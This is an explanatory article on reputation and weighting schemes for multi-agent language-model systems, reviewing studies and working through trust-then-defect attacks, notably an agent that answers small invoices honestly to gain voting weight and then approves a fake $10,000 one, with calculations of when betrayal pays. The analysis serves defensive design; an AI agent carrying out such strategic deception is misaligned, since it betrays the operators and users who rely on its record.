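# Reputation scores for language-model agents, and attacks that earn trust in order to betray it

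## What is a reputation score for an agent, and how is it computed?

A reputation score is a number that summarises someone's past behaviour and that others use to decide how far to trust them. Online marketplaces such as eBay made these scores familiar by letting buyers and sellers rate one another, and developers now apply the same idea to language-model agents. An agent here is a language model set up to answer, act or vote with some independence, under a name that others can recognise. Its track record is the list of its past answers or actions with a verdict on each, and its reputation score is whatever number a group computes from that list.

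The simplest way for agents to work as a group is to vote. Several agents answer the same question, and the most frequent answer wins. In multi-agent debate, the agents first answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own, and a rule then turns the final answers into one. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four common ways to reach that final decision: equal votes, a language model that picks or writes the answer, votes weighted by confidence, and votes weighted by earlier performance, as in the credibility-score system of Ebrahimi and colleagues. In other systems, agents compete for tasks. In the design in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, a better reputation raises an agent's chance of winning the next assignment.

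Equal votes are a sensible default when the members are about equally good. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other rule does better when all agents have the same accuracy and their errors are independent. When accuracy differs, equal votes ignore useful information. If three independent agents answer a yes/no question and are right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 82% of the time, which is worse than the best agent alone. Dishonesty does more harm than uneven accuracy. Five independent agents with 80% accuracy produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If an adversary controls two of the five and always votes for the wrong answer, the group is right only when all three honest agents are right, which happens 51% of the time.

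When one operator runs a fixed team of agents, the operator picks the models, writes the prompts, knows which agents run on the same underlying model, and can test or remove any of them. In an open market, users deal with agents they know much less about. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar agent that offers to carry out a series of financial transactions for a user. The user did not choose the model, cannot see its prompt, and may not know its principal, the person or organisation that runs the agent and has to answer for it. If the principal is out of reach, a market can ask for escrow, which is money the agent deposits in advance and loses if someone shows that it cheated. The market can also look at the agent's record. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, already provides a common interface for posting and looking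 up feedback on agents.

### The scoring loop

Reputation scores work the same way in a team and in a market. After an agent answers a question, a judge (a model, program or person) decides whether the answer was right. The group adds this verdict to the agent's track record and recomputes its score. On the next question, the score sets the agent's weight or its chance of getting the job, and the process repeats.

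Hu and colleagues point out that in human markets the loop both informs strangers and disciplines the people it rates, because a bad record loses them future business. Only the informing part carries over easily to agents. A language model whose weights stay fixed between tasks does not learn from a bad rating unless someone retrains it or includes the rating in its context. Its principal may well care about the lost business, but then the rating disciplines the principal, and only if the principal cannot easily start again under another name.

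The loop also depends on a name staying attached to the same thing. An agent consists of model weights, a system prompt, tools and memory, and its principal can replace any of them at any time without changing the name or the score. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is structurally unsuited to language-model agents and argue for constraining and monitoring their conduct in real time. This seems too strong for a fixed team, because the operator can freeze the model and the prompt, or restart the record whenever either changes. The objection is serious in an open market, where outsiders cannot check what is running behind the name.

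### Where the verdict comes from

An agent's work is easy to judge reliably when there is an answer key or a test suite, but most useful work has neither. Ai and colleagues note that measuring an agent's accuracy means comparing its answers with known correct ones over many questions, which takes substantial resources, and that in a job like automated data labelling the true label may never be known. Groups therefore use an automatic measure of quality and speed, or a judgment from the customer who issued the task, another language model, or the other agents.

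Individual contributions are also harder to rate in a debate than on eBay, where a buyer rates one seller for one parcel. Zhang and colleagues argue that the visible outcome of a debate is the joint answer, and its quality does not reveal what each member contributed. They instead estimate the quality of each individual answer from how well it agrees with the others and from the assessment of a small checking model with 1.5 billion parameters.

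Estimated verdicts may be too unreliable to make reputation scores worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues tested teams of ten agents on 100 competition mathematics problems, giving every history-based rule estimated verdicts instead of true ones. With no attacker, equal voting got 59.25% of the problems right on average, and none of the five conventional history-based rules did better. Their own system reached 66.75%, but it also inspects the current answers before weighting them. The comparison doesn't show whether the estimates or the rules were at fault, but it gives a reason not to assume that keeping a record always helps.

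Wrong verdicts distort scores in different ways, depending on their pattern. A judge that errs at random narrows the gap between good and bad agents' scores. If it gets one verdict in ten wrong, an agent that is 95% accurate appears to be 86% accurate. A judge that consistently misses one kind of error gives credit to every agent that makes it. A group that judges its members' answers by majority vote marks down any member who was right when the majority was wrong.

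An agent's score doesn't change until a verdict arrives, so an agent that handles fifty items before the first verdict handles all fifty with the weight it had at the start. If verdicts went missing at random, the score would just update more slowly, but they usually don't. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, observe that people often don't bother to leave feedback and that negative feedback is especially hard to elicit. As a result, scores no longer separate good from bad. Hu and colleagues report that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars. Silence by the agent itself raises a similar problem. If an unanswered question leaves the record unchanged, an agent can keep its record clean by not answering questions it would probably get wrong.

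### From track record to score

Jøsang and Ismail supplied what has become the standard formula, the Beta score:

score = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

An agent with no record starts at 1/2. Seven right answers and one wrong give 8/10, or 0.8. The formula treats every agent as if it began with one right and one wrong answer, and these two extra answers matter less as the record grows. An agent scores 0.667 after one right answer out of one, 0.917 after ten out of ten, and 0.990 after a hundred out of a hundred. The raw fraction of right answers would be 1 in all three cases. The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, the usual way of describing uncertainty about an unknown probability, assuming that every accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset.

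Verdicts can be partial, so a half-satisfactory answer can add 0.5 to each count. They can also carry different weights, but the simplest version of the formula leaves out the stake, which is how much is lost if the group gets a given item wrong. Ten correct answers about the weather then earn as much credit as ten about where to send a payment, and the weather credit counts in full when a payment question comes up. This flaw is called value imbalance. Jøsang and Ismail proposed a partial remedy, in which the weight of each piece of feedback grows with the value of the transaction. A single score also pools everything an agent has done, which allows cross-skill laundering, where an agent uses a good record on one skill to win trust on another that it lacks.

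The Beta score ignores the order of verdicts. It assumes that each party's behaviour follows a fixed probability (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). That assumption fails when a principal swaps the model, or when an agent behaves well only until it sees a chance to betray the group. The usual fix is a forgetting factor, a number below 1 by which the group multiplies all old evidence each round before adding the new verdict. With a factor of 0.9, the latest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on.

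An agent that gets 16 of 20 answers right has a plain Beta score of 0.773, whatever the order of its answers. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score is 0.848 if the four mistakes came first and 0.588 if they came last. Forgetting is meant to give recent answers more weight, but it also makes old successes fade. At this factor, the total evidence in the record can never exceed the equivalent of ten answers, so even an agent that is never wrong cannot score above 11/12, or 0.917. In Jøsang and Ismail's simulations, faster forgetting likewise makes the score settle sooner and at a less extreme value. At a factor of 0, only the last answer counts and the best possible score is 2/3. The operator has to choose the factor based on how fast they expect agents to change, which is usually a guess.

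Some systems for language-model agents use a moving average instead. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, the new score is a blend of the old score and the latest result, which combines the quality of the work with how much of the allotted time the agent used. This is easy to compute, and older results count for less over time. Unlike the Beta formula, though, it doesn't track how much evidence the score is based on, so a score of 0.8 after three tasks looks the same as one after three hundred.

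### When agents rate one another

Without a central judge, agents have to rate one another, and some raters are less reliable than others. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, addresses this problem in file-sharing networks by weighting each rating by the rater's own reputation. To rate another peer, a peer counts its satisfactory downloads from that peer, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides by the total of its results for all peers, so its ratings add up to 1 and it can't hand out unlimited praise. A peer with results of 6 and 3 for two others rates them 2/3 and 1/3. A peer's global trust is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the global trust of the peer that gave it. This definition is circular, but if every peer starts with equal trust and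 the calculation is repeated, the scores converge to the principal eigenvector of the table of ratings, hence the algorithm's name. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds. Each round also reserves a fixed share of trust for a few peers trusted from the start, such as the network's designers, to keep a clique from rating itself to the top.

EigenTrust values are shares of a fixed total, so they rank peers but don't estimate how often any peer is right. A peer assigns zero both to peers it has never dealt with and to peers that have treated it badly, so the values don't distinguish the two. Newcomers therefore start with nothing. Kamvar and colleagues intended this, so that a peer with a bad reputation would gain nothing by switching to a new identity.

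Designs for language-model agents have adopted this idea. *DRF* (2025), a framework for filtering agents in a team by reputation, has agents score one another's solutions and takes the rater's reputation into account. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own table of peers and combines their testimony with its own observations, so that testimony can adjust those observations but not outweigh them. Weighting raters by their reputation for work assumes that an agent that does good work also rates honestly, an assumption Kamvar and colleagues state openly for file-sharers. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary participants, but an adversary may do excellent work precisely so that others will believe its ratings.

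### From score to vote

In a weighted vote, each candidate answer collects the weights of the agents who gave it, and the answer with the largest total wins. The obvious choice is to use the score itself as the weight. It is not the best choice. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that for a question with two possible answers an agent with accuracy p should get the weight

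ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that the agent is right. The reason is short. If an agent is right nine times out of ten, its "yes" makes "yes" nine times more likely relative to "no" than before. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so adding up log-odds weights amounts to computing which answer is more probable. An agent at 50% gets weight 0, one at 60% gets 0.41, one at 90% gets 2.20 and one at 99% gets 4.60. Below 50% the weight is negative, and the agent's vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

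The proof assumes that voters are honest, that their errors are independent, that the group knows their accuracies, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. In practice the group has only each voter's track record. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) examines this case. Using the raw percentage as the accuracy fails at the extremes, because an agent with 20 right out of 20 gets an infinite weight. If every accuracy is equally likely at the outset, the best weight is ln((right + 1) / (wrong + 1)), which is the log-odds of the Beta score. In the paper's simulations of five voters with randomly drawn accuracies, this weight beat both the raw-percentage weight and a crude rule that weights each voter by the share it got right minus one half, at every record length. The raw-percentage weight needed about 60 past answers per voter to overtake the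 crude rule.

Language models violate the independence assumption. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) describes a medical question that a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got wrong because almost all of them made the same mistake. Four models from four different developers, with an average accuracy of only 72%, got it right by three votes to one. Adding more models does not eliminate errors they share. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time and a shared hidden factor gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5. By the formula that Turkmen and colleagues derive, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of such models would get about 12% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the error rate would fall to zero. Five agents running on one model therefore should not each earn full weight, however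 good their individual records are. Zhang and colleagues limit the combined influence of such a group.

### An example with three agents

Suppose agent A has been right on 20 of 20 past questions, and agents B and C on 16 of 20 each. The Beta scores are 21/22 = 0.955 for A and 17/22 = 0.773 for each of the others. The log-odds weights are ln 21 = 3.04 and ln(17/5) = 1.22. Now suppose A answers yes to a new yes/no question, while B and C answer no.

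| Weight for each agent | A | B and C together | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1 | 2 | B and C |
| Beta score | 0.955 | 1.545 | B and C |
| Share right minus one half | 0.50 | 0.60 | B and C |
| Log-odds of the Beta score | 3.04 | 2.45 | A |

With three agents, using the scores as weights gives the same result as a head count as long as B and C each score above one half, because their sum then exceeds 1 and no single score can reach 1. Log-odds weights have no upper limit, so one agent can outweigh the other two. If the scores are the true accuracies and the errors are independent, A has about a 65% chance of being right in this disagreement, so following A is the better choice, though it could easily be wrong. Over all questions, always following A gives 95.5% right answers, compared with 93.2% for the head count.

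So the better rule gains about two percentage points but lets one agent decide everything. According to Ai and colleagues, the weighted vote is strictly more accurate than every one of its members unless one member's weight equals or exceeds that of all the others combined. A's weight is just above that threshold. If A had answered 19 of 20 questions correctly, its weight would be ln 10 = 2.30, and B and C together would outvote it. They would also outvote A if the judge erred at random on one verdict in ten. The judge would then record about 18 of A's 20 correct answers as correct, and the totals would be 1.85 for A and 1.87 for B and C.

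An agent's weight also depends on the number of options. For a question with K possible answers, Ai and colleagues derive the weight ln((K − 1) × p / (1 − p)), assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, this adds ln 3, or 1.10, to each agent's weight. A then has 4.14, and B and C together have 4.65 if they name the same alternative, so A loses. Two agents who err independently will seldom choose the same wrong option out of three, so their agreement is itself evidence that their answer is right. This reasoning fails if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

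The example also shows why a group should not use its own decision as the verdict. As long as A outweighs B and C combined, the group's answer to a yes/no question is always A's. The record would then show A as right every time, whether or not it was.

A, B and C are honest, and each keeps one name. In a trust-then-defect attack, an agent behaves well until its score is high, then uses the influence to do harm. Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar case on eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805 after two of them had built up good ratings, partly through honest sales. Cold start is the period in which a new agent's record is too short to score reliably, so a capable newcomer and a useless one look much the same. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and coming back under a new one. This helps the agent whenever a newcomer's score is better than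 the score it left behind. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that appear independent, and can have them vote together or praise one another.

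## Do scores protect a team against agents that are wrong from the start?

An adversary that answers every question wrong should be the easiest kind to stop. Suppose three of five agents always lie and the two honest ones are right 80% of the time. In an equal vote, the liars win whenever they agree. If every answer is graded correctly, then after ten questions each liar has a Beta score of 1/12, or 0.083, while an honest agent with eight right answers has 0.75. When votes are weighted by score, the three liars together have a weight of 0.25, so either honest agent alone can outvote them. Real teams are harder to protect because someone has to grade the answers, and because agents often talk before they answer, so a liar can mislead an honest agent into voting for a wrong answer.

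In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) tested a scoring system on teams in which most agents were adversaries from the start.

### How the credibility score works

Each agent in the team drafts an answer, exchanges messages with some of the others and may revise. Another language model, the coordinator, then reads the final answers and each agent's credibility score and writes the team's answer. The scores are numbers in the coordinator's prompt, so it may not weigh the answers in proportion to them. When the agents don't exchange messages, the system can use a formula instead of a coordinator. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages these lists using the scores as weights, and picks the answer closest to the average.

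Every score starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge model gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1, comparing it with a reference solution if there is one. The system then divides responsibility for the answer among the agents, as contributions that add up to 1, and updates each score:

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The learning rate, which Ebrahimi and colleagues set to 0.1, limits how far one question can move a score. An agent with a score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.4 moves to 0.52 if the team earns a reward of 1, and to 0.48 if the reward is −1. Contribution measures influence, good or bad, so an agent that persuades the whole team to accept a wrong answer has a large contribution and loses the most. Unlike the Beta score, this rule doesn't depend directly on whether the agent's own answer was right, so the result depends heavily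 on how the system divides the credit.

### Dividing credit and blame

One way to do this is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a group's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each arrival changes the group's earnings by an amount that depends on who is already there. A member's share is the average of that change over every possible order of arrival.

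The Shapley value, which averages an agent's effect on the team's reward over every order in which the agents could join, can credit the one agent that was right on a losing team. In an example with three agents, the team answers by majority vote and earns 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a tie. A and B are right and C is wrong. If C joins first, the reward drops from 0 to −1. A then brings it back to 0, and B raises it to 1. Over all six orders, A and B average 5/6 each and C averages −2/3, which adds up to the team's reward of 1. If B had been wrong too, the team would have lost, but A would still get 2/3, and B and C would get −5/6 each. Making the contributions add up to 1 requires dividing these values by the team's reward, which the update formula then multiplies back in. With a learning rate of 0.1 and starting scores of 0.5, A would rise to 0.533 despite the loss,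 and B and C would fall to 0.458.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require a reward for every possible subset of the team, which means 32 subsets for five agents and more than a million for twenty. If the agents talk, each subset would also need its own conversation, because an agent's answers depend on which other agents take part. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use Shapley values only when agents answer alone. For teams that talk, the judge model reads the message log and estimates each agent's contribution. The agents never see these estimates, which is meant to keep them from gaming the system.

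The judge's estimates lie between 0 and 1, so unlike Shapley values they can't be negative. Under the printed formula, a right answer would therefore raise the score of every agent with any influence, including a liar that had argued against it. The paper's worked examples seem to follow a different rule. In one, the team earns a reward of −1, and the agents with a contribution of 0 gain about 2%, the agent with 0.2 is unchanged, and those with 0.4 lose about 2%. These figures fit the formula only if one first subtracts an equal share, here 1/5, from each contribution. After a wrong answer, an agent then loses credibility only if it had more than an equal share of the influence.

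The same example shows how roughly the judge can divide credit. One agent gave the wrong answer C throughout, and C became the team's answer. The judge put the agent's contribution at exactly 0.2, so its score stayed at 0.514, the highest in the team. Scores also move slowly. An agent that loses 2% of its current score on every question needs 35 questions to lose half its score.

### Three adversaries out of five

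For the main experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues built teams of five agents from small open models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and Mistral and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion each. The same model also served as coordinator, and the stronger GPT-4o mini was the judge. Two agents tried to answer correctly. The other three had instructions throughout to produce a wrong answer and make it look plausible, so no adversary behaved well at first and turned against the team later.

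The agents talked in one of two layouts. In the first, the system drew six random links between agents for each question. In the second, it arranged the agents in a chain ordered by credibility, and each talked only to its neighbours. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the same coordinator with and without the scores.

| Model | Layout | Without scores | With scores |
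|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | random links | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | chain | 23% | 43% |
| Mistral | random links | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral | chain | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 | random links | 65% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | chain | 50% | 60% |

The scores helped in all six cases, and most in the Llama chain (the paper's text gives 42% there instead of 43%). Results on other tasks varied more. On open research questions, Llama with random links rose from 1% to 52%, while Mistral in a chain fell from 84% to 77%. In another chain test, where four of the five agents were adversaries, the team with scores again did better. But only that team's chain was sorted by credibility, so the sorting may explain part of the gain.

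Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries from one to four on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The scored team's accuracy stayed at about 31% throughout, while the other methods never exceeded 24%. They take this as a sign of stability, but guessing among the four options would get 25%, so a team that scores 31% with only one adversary has little accuracy to lose.

Plain majority voting beat the credibility scores on GSM8K with all three models, which is surprising because three of the five voters were trying to be wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during the conversation, perhaps because the honest agents persuaded them. They also suspect that the judge makes more mistakes in dividing credit when the reasoning is complicated. The answer format is probably a third reason. A free-form mathematics problem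 has many possible wrong answers, so adversaries who don't coordinate may split their votes while the two honest agents agree. With only four options, adversaries pick the same wrong answer more often, and the scores did beat majority voting on the multiple-choice questions.

A team may also do better if its agents don't talk to each other. When Llama agents answered GSM8K questions separately, picking the answer closest to the plain average got 54% right, and using the scores as weights raised this to 57.6%. Both figures are higher than the 47.5% that the scored team reached with random links. On GSM8K, the choice of set-up therefore seems to have mattered more than the scores, though the comparison isn't clean because the two set-ups combine answers differently. On the harder MATH problems, the talking team did better, with 40% against 32.75%.

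### What happens when the judge is weak

In these experiments the judge was a stronger model than the agents, and for the mathematics problems it could see a reference solution. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. Whether this means percentage points or a share of the original 75.5%, the team ended up well below the 65% it had reached without scores. The weaker judge sometimes failed to follow the format, and returned two contributions for a team of five.

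A stronger judge can also fail if the task is hard to check. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o mini was given both a reference solution and test functions, but it often gave full reward to code that didn't work. On a sample of 50 problems, a single agent solved 32% before talking to the others and 16% afterwards. The scored team solved 16% when its agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random, so the scores recovered none of the lost accuracy. Running the tests would presumably have given better verdicts than asking a model to read them.

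A team could use a better judge, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that it might then make more sense to have the judge do the task itself. This objection is strong when a question is as hard to check as to answer, but weaker when checking is easy, as with code that comes with good tests.

Scores can still help when verdicts are noisy. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics test with estimated verdicts, equal voting lost its lead once three of the ten agents were malicious. The Beta score then did best among the conventional rules, averaging 54.4%. The gain depends on the task. On programming problems, the best conventional rule lost less than two points under attack, so a score had little room to improve the result. These averages cover seven kinds of attack, including two in which the malicious agents first build up a good record, so they don't isolate the case of agents that are wrong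 from the start.

### Using reputation to choose who works

A team can also use scores to decide which agents take part. In *DRF*, a core agent picks three agents for each programming task from a pool of 6, 12 or 18. It chooses them based on reputation, cost and a bonus for agents it has rarely tried, so one bad early result doesn't exclude an agent forever. Each agent starts with a reputation of 0.5, which goes up if its peers' weighted rating of its solution reaches a threshold and down if it doesn't.

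With 18 agents in the pool, *DRF* solved 92.9% of the programming problems, against 88.3% for DyLAN, the best rival system. On logic puzzles, where *DRF* picked five agents, it reached 70.5% against 66.2%. One advantage *DRF* has over DyLAN is that it can keep a poor agent out of later rounds.

The bad agents in this test were easy to spot. All agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and a prompt gave each one low, medium or high ability. A "malicious" agent was one with low ability, whose answers were mostly wrong. Ability levels never changed, so again no agent earned trust and then betrayed it. The prompt for rating others also doesn't mention ability, so the bad agents apparently rated their peers as honestly as everyone else.

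Two details of the design would matter more against a cleverer opponent. First, the printed formula makes the penalty for a poor solution proportional to the solution's rating, so an agent loses less reputation for a worthless answer than for a mediocre one. This may be a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the opposite. Second, agents with a reputation above 0.9 are exempt from further reputation checks. This is harmless when ability is fixed, but an agent planning a betrayal could earn a reputation above 0.9 and then give bad answers without facing those checks.

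### Letting a model work out whom to trust

The systems described so far reduce an agent's past to a number. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, instead let a language model judge its peers by reading their past answers. The model gets a new question, four peers' answers to it, and a history of those peers' answers to five earlier questions. The history doesn't show which answers were correct, so the model has to work that out itself.

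Putting all of this in one prompt didn't work well. In a preliminary test with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, Zhou and colleagues trained small models by rewarding right answers. They then swapped the peers' roles on the new question only. A model that relied on the history should have followed the peer that was now wrong, but a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it was mostly judging the answers to the new question.

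Their solution was to split the work into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the raw history. In one version, the model also names the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage, and the small models get a reward in training for naming the right one.

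The main tests used MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the adversarial setting, one peer always gave the correct answer with a justification, and the other three gave wrong answers with subtle errors in their reasoning. A trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that saw only the peers' final answers got up to 85.6% on MMLU-Pro. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which saw the same answers without any history and had no comparable training, got 75.6%, or nine fewer questions out of 90. On GPQA, the smaller model got 67.5% and the larger one 70%, a difference of one question out of 40.

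Larger models did better still. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading models at the time, went from 90% to 100% on GPQA, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 84.4% to 97.8% on MMLU-Pro. These scores are less remarkable because one peer was always right, so a model could get everything right by finding that peer and copying it. When the peers were four ordinary models of different strength, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Gemini 3 Pro's GPQA score rose from 90% to 92.5% with one version of the method and fell to 85% with the other.

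Finding the reliable peer also requires some knowledge of the subject. On MMLU-Pro, most models identified the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, the 4-billion-parameter model did so only 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is another case of the weak judge problem, because a model that can't answer the old questions has trouble telling which peer got them right.

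Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when a trusted peer changes. They repeated the swap with the two-stage method, so that the peer with the perfect history gave a wrong answer to the new question. Gemini 3 Flash had scored 96.7% on MMLU-Pro with one version of the method and 84.4% without any history. With the swap, it scored 46.7%. GPT-5-mini fell much less, from 85.6% to 81.1%, but the history had raised its score by only about one point.

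Zhou and colleagues reasonably see the drop as evidence that the models use the profiles. It also gives a rough measure of the harm from misplaced trust. For Gemini 3 Flash, the profiles added about 12 points when the trusted peer stayed reliable and subtracted about 38 when it became unreliable. If the peer were unreliable on a random quarter of the questions, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. This assumes that every question matters equally and the peer doesn't choose when to become unreliable. The researchers did the swapping in the experiment, but a real adversary could wait for the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage.

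## How does an agent earn trust on easy items and spend it on important ones?

For example, agents A, B and C might check a company's incoming invoices and vote on whether each one is genuine. Most invoices are for about $100, but occasionally one is for $10,000. A's principal wants the company to pay a fake $10,000 invoice. If A approved every fake from the start, it would soon have a bad record and little influence, so it works carefully at first.

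In an open market, A would bid for small, easy jobs, but in a fixed team, where every agent sees every item, it answers whatever it gets. It answers correctly, which raises its score, until the fake $10,000 invoice arrives and A votes to pay it. Afterwards it either leaves, perhaps to return under another name, or goes back to honest work until its score has recovered.

A needs skill for this, because it has to judge low-value items correctly and tell them apart from high-value ones. A capable language model reading invoices can do both without much difficulty. Until A votes on the fake, its record is the same as that of an honest agent with equal accuracy, so no formula that uses only the record can distinguish them. The formula does determine how much A can do with the trust it has earned.

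### Value imbalance

If $100 is one unit of stake, 20 ordinary invoices have a stake of 1 each and the fake has a stake of 100. An agent that is right on the 20 and wrong on the fake is right 95% of the time by count, but only 17% by stake (20 units out of 120). The plain Beta score counts answers, so it gives A 21/23, or 0.913, the same score it would give an honest agent that had misjudged one $100 invoice.

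*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) lists value imbalance among the weaknesses of some reputation systems for online markets. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy, weighting old verdicts by their stakes, would lower A's score to 21/122, or 0.172, but only after the company had paid. Before the fake invoice arrived, every item in the record had a stake of 1, so the weighted and plain scores were both 0.955. The weighting stops A from doing it again, but that helps little if A's principal wanted only one fake invoice paid.

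### How many lies a good record buys

Suppose the three agents have the same records after 20 rounds as in the earlier example. Under log-odds weights, A's weight of 3.04 exceeds the combined 2.45 of B and C, so the company pays the fake.

If a correct verdict follows at once and B and C stay right for the rest of the attack, A now has 20 right and one wrong, which gives it a weight of ln(21/2) = 2.35. B and C each have 17 right out of 21, and their combined weight of 2.56 is enough to outvote A if it lies again.

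The longer A stays honest, the more false votes it can win afterward. After 60 rounds in which A is always right and B and C are right 80% of the time, A can win three false votes in a row.

| Vote | A | B and C together | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lie | 4.11 | 2.65 | A |
| Second lie | 3.42 | 2.69 | A |
| Third lie | 3.01 | 2.73 | A |
| Fourth lie | 2.72 | 2.77 | B and C |

A loses the most weight on its first lie. Its weight is ln((right + 1) / (wrong + 1)), so the first error doubles the denominator and lowers the weight by 0.69. The second lowers it by 0.41 and the third by 0.29. Over a very long record, A could win about one false vote for every 18 honest rounds.

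A could also spread out its lies. If B and C again get eight out of ten right, ten more good rounds after the single lie at round 21 are enough to put A back in charge, with a weight of 2.74 against their 2.62. A could repeat this for as long as the company kept using it, and its record would never look worse than that of a good agent that makes occasional mistakes.

The company gains little from giving A extra influence. During the 20 honest rounds, an unweighted majority vote would have been wrong only when B and C were both wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens 4% of the time, or 0.8 times in 20 rounds. Giving A the deciding vote saves the company about $80 at most, and then costs it $10,000. With an unweighted vote, or with plain Beta scores as weights, A would not have won any of these votes.

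Log-odds weights can still stop the first lie if each past answer is scaled by the value of its invoice relative to the one being decided. Twenty $100 invoices add up to a fifth of one $10,000 invoice, so for the large decision A has 0.2 right answers instead of 20, and a weight of ln(1.2) = 0.18. B and C each have 0.16 right and 0.04 wrong, which gives them a combined weight of 0.22, so they outvote A. Under this rule A would need nearly 600 honest rounds before it could get the fake invoice approved, and by then it would have handled almost $60,000 of invoices correctly to steal $10,000. The drawback is that an honest expert who has only seen small invoices also gets almost no extra weight on large ones.

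### A rule that forgives quickly

The credibility rule of Ebrahimi and colleagues makes the attack even easier. With their learning rate of 0.1 and a contribution of 0.5, a good round multiplies an agent's score by 1.05 and a betrayal multiplies it by 0.95. A score that starts at 0.5 reaches its cap of 1 in 15 good rounds. If the agent then betrays the team once, two good rounds bring its score back to the cap. From the cap, it would have to betray the team 14 times in a row to fall below its starting score.

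The result doesn't depend much on the details. If the judge put all the blame on the traitor, the loss would be 10%. The worked examples in the paper suggest that the system first subtracts an equal share from each contribution. In that case, an agent in a team of five needs 24 good rounds to reach the cap and loses 3% for a betrayal.

The reward in this rule lies between −1 and 1, so a $10,000 mistake counts no more than a $100 one. If an operator cut the reward on small items to a hundredth of its size, A would need about 1,400 good rounds to reach the cap, but it would still lose only 5% for the betrayal.

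Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, say that people usually build a reputation slowly and can lose it quickly. Here the score rises and falls at about the same speed. A harsher penalty would be easy to add, such as halving the score after any serious error. But Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, points out that making losses larger than gains works only if identities are not free to create. Otherwise, the agent can drop the damaged name and start again. A harsh penalty also falls on honest agents, which sometimes make serious errors.

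### When betrayal pays

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. The only way to show reliability is to act reliably, so both friends and enemies become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) summarizes this work as showing that an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend to get better opportunities later, and that the partnership lasts until someone exploits the trust for gain.

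When to cash in depends on what the enemy gives up by doing so. Let G be the extra gain from lying now instead of telling the truth. Let V be the value of entering the next round with trust intact, and W the value of entering it after getting caught. A discount factor d, a number below 1, reduces future gains because they come later and might not come at all. Lying pays when

G > d × (V − W)

The gain from lying grows with the stake of the current item, but the loss it must outweigh depends only on the future. An enemy therefore tells the truth when the stake is low and lies once it passes a threshold.

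To see where the threshold lies, take an adversary that earns nothing from honest work and gains the full stake of any item on which it misleads the group. One betrayal ends its career, so W is 0. Each round has a 5% chance of bringing an item with a stake of 100, and otherwise the stake is 1. The discount factor is 0.95. If the adversary waits for a large item, the value of being trusted at the start of a round satisfies

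V = 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.95 × V

The first term covers the case where a large item arrives now, and the second covers a small item, after which the adversary is still trusted and waits again. This gives V = 51.3, and multiplying by the discount factor gives a threshold of about 49. The adversary would therefore not lie on an item worth 1, or even on an unexpected item worth 40, because waiting is worth more. Seeing an agent behave well on a few medium-sized items may reassure a group, but an adversary that expects a larger item would behave the same way.

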